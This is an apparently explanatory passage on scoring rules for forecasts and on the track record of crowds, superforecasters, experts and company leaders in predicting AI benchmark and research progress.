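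Bot makers choose models partly for their differences. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in FutureEval's spring tournament, included Grok because its errors overlapped less with the other models' errors. Organizers of human crowds could also try to preserve differences among forecasters. Metaculus already hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that early forecasts don't sway later ones. LEAP could ask panelists for a forecast before they consult any AI, let them revise it afterwards, and record which model they used. If the revised forecasts were closer together but no more accurate on average, the organizers would know to publish the first set.

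## Scoring forecasts and the record on AI questions

A good scoring rule rewards people for entering the probability they believe. Organizers mostly use two such rules.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an AI system a 10% chance of winning a contest and it wins, her Brier score is

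(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

If it had lost, her score would have been 0.10² = 0.01. Lower is better.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. If she gave an AI a 10% chance of winning, she scores ln 0.10 = −2.30 if it wins and ln 0.90 = −0.11 if it loses.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
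|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a slightly worse Brier score than one who gave it 10%, but twice the logarithmic penalty. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty, which Metaculus prevents by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

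Under both rules, forecasters get the best average score by entering the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 10% and enters 10% expects a Brier score of 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she enters 0% to look decisive, or 20% to be safe, her expected score worsens to 0.10.

For numeric questions, the equivalent of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecaster's curve as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts (is the answer below 1, below 2, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the answer is 50, someone certain of 45 is wrong only about the thresholds between 45 and 50, so her score is 0.05. Someone certain of 20 gets 0.30. The logarithmic rule depends only on the curve's height at the right answer, so it gives no credit for a near miss.

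Organizers also have to choose which forecast to score, because people update their forecasts over time. If a crowd says 20% for nine months and 90% in the tenth, and the event happens, its last forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, but its average score over the ten months is 0.58. Studies of AI forecasts have scored them at different points, so their results aren't always comparable.

### How little one outcome shows

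A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. When an event with a 10% forecast happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or unlucky. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one says 10% while the other says 30%. If the event happens, the odds are three to one that the second had the better estimate. If it doesn't, the odds are only nine to seven in favor of the first.

It takes a surprisingly long record to separate two decent forecasters. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 10%. The better one's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, but on a single question chance moves the difference by about 0.08 either way. For the average difference to stand out at twice its margin of chance, they need

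(2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01)² = 256

independent questions. Few studies of AI forecasts have had half that many.

Researchers also check calibration, for example by seeing whether about a tenth of the events forecast at around 10% happened. This too needs many questions, and a forecaster can pass without being useful. Someone who forecasts the average frequency of such events for every question is perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing about the individual events.

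### Questions from before ChatGPT

The oldest large set of forecasts here is a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall. Early and late errors can cancel out in an overall judgment, but this result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always expect AI advances later than they arrive.

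On Metaculus, by contrast, a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions found weak evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress (cited in Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The review took each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur, the forecasts implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. If the questions had been independent and the forecasts right, the chance of so few would have been only 2.5%. But a slow year for AI would have affected many of the questions at once, so the result is less surprising than that. Some developments also failed to occur because nobody attempted them.

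The crowd made a different mistake on the numeric questions in that review, where it was unbiased but far too sure of itself. Eight of the 16 outcomes were faster than the crowd expected and eight were slower, but only two landed in the middle half of its range, where eight should have been.

In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its record on AI questions after a critic described its yes-or-no forecasts as "near chance". The critic used a small subset of questions, on which the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237. On the full set of 64 questions, the score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50% and 0.33 for forecasting random probabilities.

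| Metaculus AI questions resolved by early 2023 | Community prediction | Forecast weighted by track record | Forecast that assumes no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 numeric questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

A Brier score of 0.207 is only 17% better than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting 50% on every question, but even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event can't score well if most of those probabilities are near 50%. Her average score on events with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is above 0.207 whenever *p* is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time through bad luck alone. The critic was therefore too harsh in calling the score "near chance", but 64 questions are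 too few to show that the crowd was good.

The crowd did better on numeric questions, where it beat the uninformed forecast by 44%. The forecast weighted by track record did slightly worse than the crowd on these questions but better on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus extremized that weighted forecast, which made it worse on questions where the crowd was already overconfident.

### The AI Progress Tournament

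Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prize money for accuracy. The tournament had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved, and Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy, analyzed them.

To test for bias, he looked at where each outcome fell within the crowd's curve. If a crowd is unbiased and states its uncertainty accurately, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of its curves, a tenth in the next, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread about that evenly, but the overall result hid two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but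 that could have been chance.

Prieto considers the interpretation that AI advances faster than people expect while its effects lag behind, but he gives reasons to doubt it. One of the computing measures covered the world's top supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. And most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

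About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve, which spreads probability evenly across the possible answers, much like saying 50% on a yes-or-no question. The average logarithmic score, measured against a flat curve, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. If these are natural logarithms, the crowd's curve was typically twice as high as a flat one at the right answer, compared with nearly nine times as high across all numeric questions. Either AI was harder to predict or the questions attracted less careful forecasts, and we can't tell which from the scores. Prieto found no sign that questions with more forecasters did better, but every question had at least 25, and adding forecasters beyond that number improves accuracy little.

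When these forecasters overestimated an outcome, they were usually far off. More than half of the outcomes below their median fell in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about a fifth would have.

### The MATH surprise

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

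| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%. The crowd expected it to rise to about 13% within a year, but it rose to about 50%. Steinhardt had been surprised that the same crowd forecast more than 50% for 2025, because he thought that was too high, but a model reached that level in 2022.

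The contest's software limited how wide a curve people could draw, which explains some of the size of the miss but not all of it. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought that a score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score with no limit on the curve. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after that score was actually reached.

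The result also depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3%, from a model called Minerva, on the date the question resolved. By Steinhardt's account the previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published the result a day later, the crowd's 12.7% would have counted as an overestimate, even though AI would have been just as capable. The forecast for the next year would still have been much too low.

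Steinhardt thought at the time that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. He had based his original view on informal evidence, such as a remark that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt made in July 2022 for June 2023 with other people's. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, so he had expected slightly too much. He slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus forecasters had similar distributions and did a little better. The Hypermind crowd did well on MATH, but its MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year running. Steinhardt had written in advance that its MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining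 two existing models should already have given 74.2%.

As with Minerva, the accuracy of the MATH forecast depended on the question's rules. The paper that reported 69.6% also had another technique that added about ten points, but that technique used training data the question didn't allow. With those points included, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low.

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the experts and then the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and then Hypermind. The year before, he had judged experts by hallway conversations, but he now thought they could forecast well if they gave formal numbers and had some incentive to be right. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks, though, and the tournament's forecasts were for a later year, so he had to compare them with Metaculus' newer forecast instead of an outcome.

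### Superforecasters against experts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the tournament's two groups of forecasters had assigned to the advances AI went on to make.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
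| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, not 100%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore a very good forecast. Their other figures were low, and the superforecasters' were much lower.

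The experts may have done better on MATH partly because they followed the news. Minerva came out just as the first round of forecasts was due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, so they saw almost no chance of a higher score, even though Minerva had already nearly reached 55%. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but not by enough.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters stay ahead for years on geopolitical questions. The tournament results suggest that they lose this lead against specialists on technical questions. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of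 the public, whose typical score would have put them in the bottom 3% of participants.

The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

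Individual participants couldn't beat either of two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the recent trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, which made these rules hard to beat. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

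### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organizers had hoped the early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the people who were right about 2024 also gave AI a high chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, that would be a reason to worry. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

A weak correlation was likely even if a real link exists. Participants were about equally accurate, so luck accounts for much of the difference between their scores. If luck explains 80% of the variation in short-run scores, a true correlation of 0.5 between skill and long-run views would show up as

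0.5 × √0.20 = 0.22,

and with only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, the share of luck could be higher still. The result therefore leaves the long-run argument where it was.

In a second test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* divided respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 into those who expected AI to do every job better than people by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group's slight lead was not statistically significant. People can also agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect general AI late because she thinks high scores have little to do with it, and if she is wrong, the accuracy of her benchmark forecasts will not show it.

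Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that general AI exists. This question comes closer to the long-run dispute, though it depends on one person's opinion. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be −4.61 and the experts' −2.41. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score higher by less than 0.1.

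### Forecasts since late 2024

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved one.

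A miss of 28 years sounds like the worst forecast in this record, but a median date alone can't be scored. A researcher who thinks a solution is equally likely in any year, with an even chance by 2054, gives it a

1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%

chance within two years. That is a poor forecast for something that happened, with a logarithmic score of −3.1, but it is not absurd. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad was worse.

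The researchers' predicted dates have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in between, so some of the shift was a response to real news. But the organizers also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so they were partly polling different people.

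A forecast of slow progress can also be right if its deadline is close. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a solution before July 2025. None came, so the median forecast had an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. OpenAI announced its solution 14 months after the deadline. Forecasters with the same outlook would have looked excellent or foolish depending on the deadline the question's writers chose.

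Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the widest range of forecasters. It reviews what superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the public and Todd himself had expected over the previous 18 months. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected the advances leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

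He reports that, as a LEAP panelist, he forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, but models had already passed 40% by the end of 2025. He forecast 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, and a model had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts were, or seemed likely to be, within his stated ranges, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

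Todd's ranking is informative, but it comes from an essay, not a scored tournament. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and LEAP's panelists gave numbers for fixed dates, while company leaders made remarks in interviews and essays that need interpretation. Choosing different remarks can reverse the ranking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had come due, and four of those had failed because they overestimated how fast AI would progress. Heads of AI companies made three of the failed predictions: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

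Todd and the Ledger may both be right about the company leaders. The Ledger applies deadlines strictly, so it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd considers how late it was and counts the same prediction as slightly too optimistic. Five predictions are also a very small sample, and highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme.

*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, something they expected to take ten months would take more than fifteen. With more data, they put the figure at 75% by July 2026. The figure also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75%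 in February, though they consider that a worse measure.

By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought they had also underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI now does so much of the research. If that is right, the speedup is five months ahead of their scenario. They didn't expect this, and they brought forward their date for AI that can replace all human AI researchers to 2027. METR's estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so it may be too early to say that their earlier forecast was too slow.

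### Do crowds always underestimate AI?

Much of the recent record supports the claim that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low in both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament. LEAP's panelists were too low on FrontierMath and programming, and nearly everyone was too low on revenue. But these results overlap more than this list suggests.

Consider the superforecasters' four figures from 2022, all of which were 20.1% or lower. If the superforecasters had been unbiased and the four outcomes independent, the chance of this would have been

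0.201⁴ ≈ 0.0016,

or about 1 in 600. But the outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of them. If they had moved in perfect step, the chance would have been 20%, which is no great surprise. The truth is somewhere in between. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them.

Dependence weakens the evidence on the other side too. The AI Digest respondents' medians for 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, which looks like strong evidence against a general bias. If the correlation between forecast errors on the five benchmarks was 0.8, though, they were worth only

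5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent questions. A crowd that guesses the year's overall pace correctly will be right about most benchmarks at once, and one that guesses it wrong will miss most of them.

Reviewing only resolved questions can also make a perfectly calibrated crowd appear to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. If the crowd gives each of 100 AI milestones a one-in-four chance of being reached within three years, about 25 will have been reached by then, all before the crowd's median dates. Someone who reviews only those questions will find that the crowd was too slow every time.

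The 2021 review of Metaculus ran into this problem. Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than expected, but the reviewer also checked the 34 still open. The crowd had thought 11 of the 41 questions at least 25% likely to resolve by then. Even on the lowest reading of those forecasts, about six should have resolved, and only four had. The crowd had seemed to expect resolutions too late, but counting the open questions showed that it expected them slightly too early. The Olympiad question from 2022 needs the same caution, since it was a date question and could resolve by 2025 only if AI won, though a forecast of 2.3% is low enough to count as a bad miss anyway.

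The choice of benchmarks also affects the record. People design benchmarks around things that AI does badly, so forecasting usually begins when scores are near the bottom. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, the crowd forecast 12.7%. That forecast could be at most six points too high, because a record can't fall, but it could be 87 points too low. Even an unbiased crowd will make its largest errors by forecasting too low, and those are the ones people write about. Almost nobody revisits forecasts about adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than expected.

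Several crowds have overestimated developments in AI, at different times. Metaculus forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. In 2023 their median date for a weakly general AI was January 2026, and that question stayed open. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the wider economy by now.

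A simple test is to treat the bias as constant and correct for it. The crowd would have been right on MATH in 2022 if it had multiplied its odds by seven. The table shows the same correction applied to later forecasts with comparable results.

| Forecast | Original | Corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 82% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 98% | 80.9% |
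| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 60% | 91% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 14% | 53% | 53% a year early |

The correction makes three of the four AI Digest forecasts worse, and the FrontierMath forecast much worse. It makes the LEAP forecast much better, though probably still too low. The factor of seven comes from the most extreme miss on record, and a smaller factor would do less harm. Doubling the odds would have improved the OSWorld and Cybench forecasts, but it would still have moved FrontierMath to 57% and SWE-bench Verified to 94%, both further from the actual results.

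The size of the error therefore depends on the crowd. AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely and mostly expected it to transform the world soon, were roughly right about the pace of benchmark progress in 2025. LEAP's experts and superforecasters were too cautious about the same period. Superforecasters mostly earned their title by forecasting geopolitics, where it is usually safest to assume that little will change. If AI had stalled in 2025, that assumption would have put them at the top of Todd's ranking.

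Changes in the pace of progress explain much of the remaining error. A crowd that forecasts halfway between a fast and a slow trend, as Todd often did, will be too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. The 2021 review covered a period in which the crowd's forecasts were, if anything, slightly too high. Most of the underestimates that people now cite come from the jump in language models in 2022 and the faster progress since 2024. Dozens of questions came due in those two periods, but they are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than dozens of independent errors would be, because each period surprised forecasters on many questions at once.
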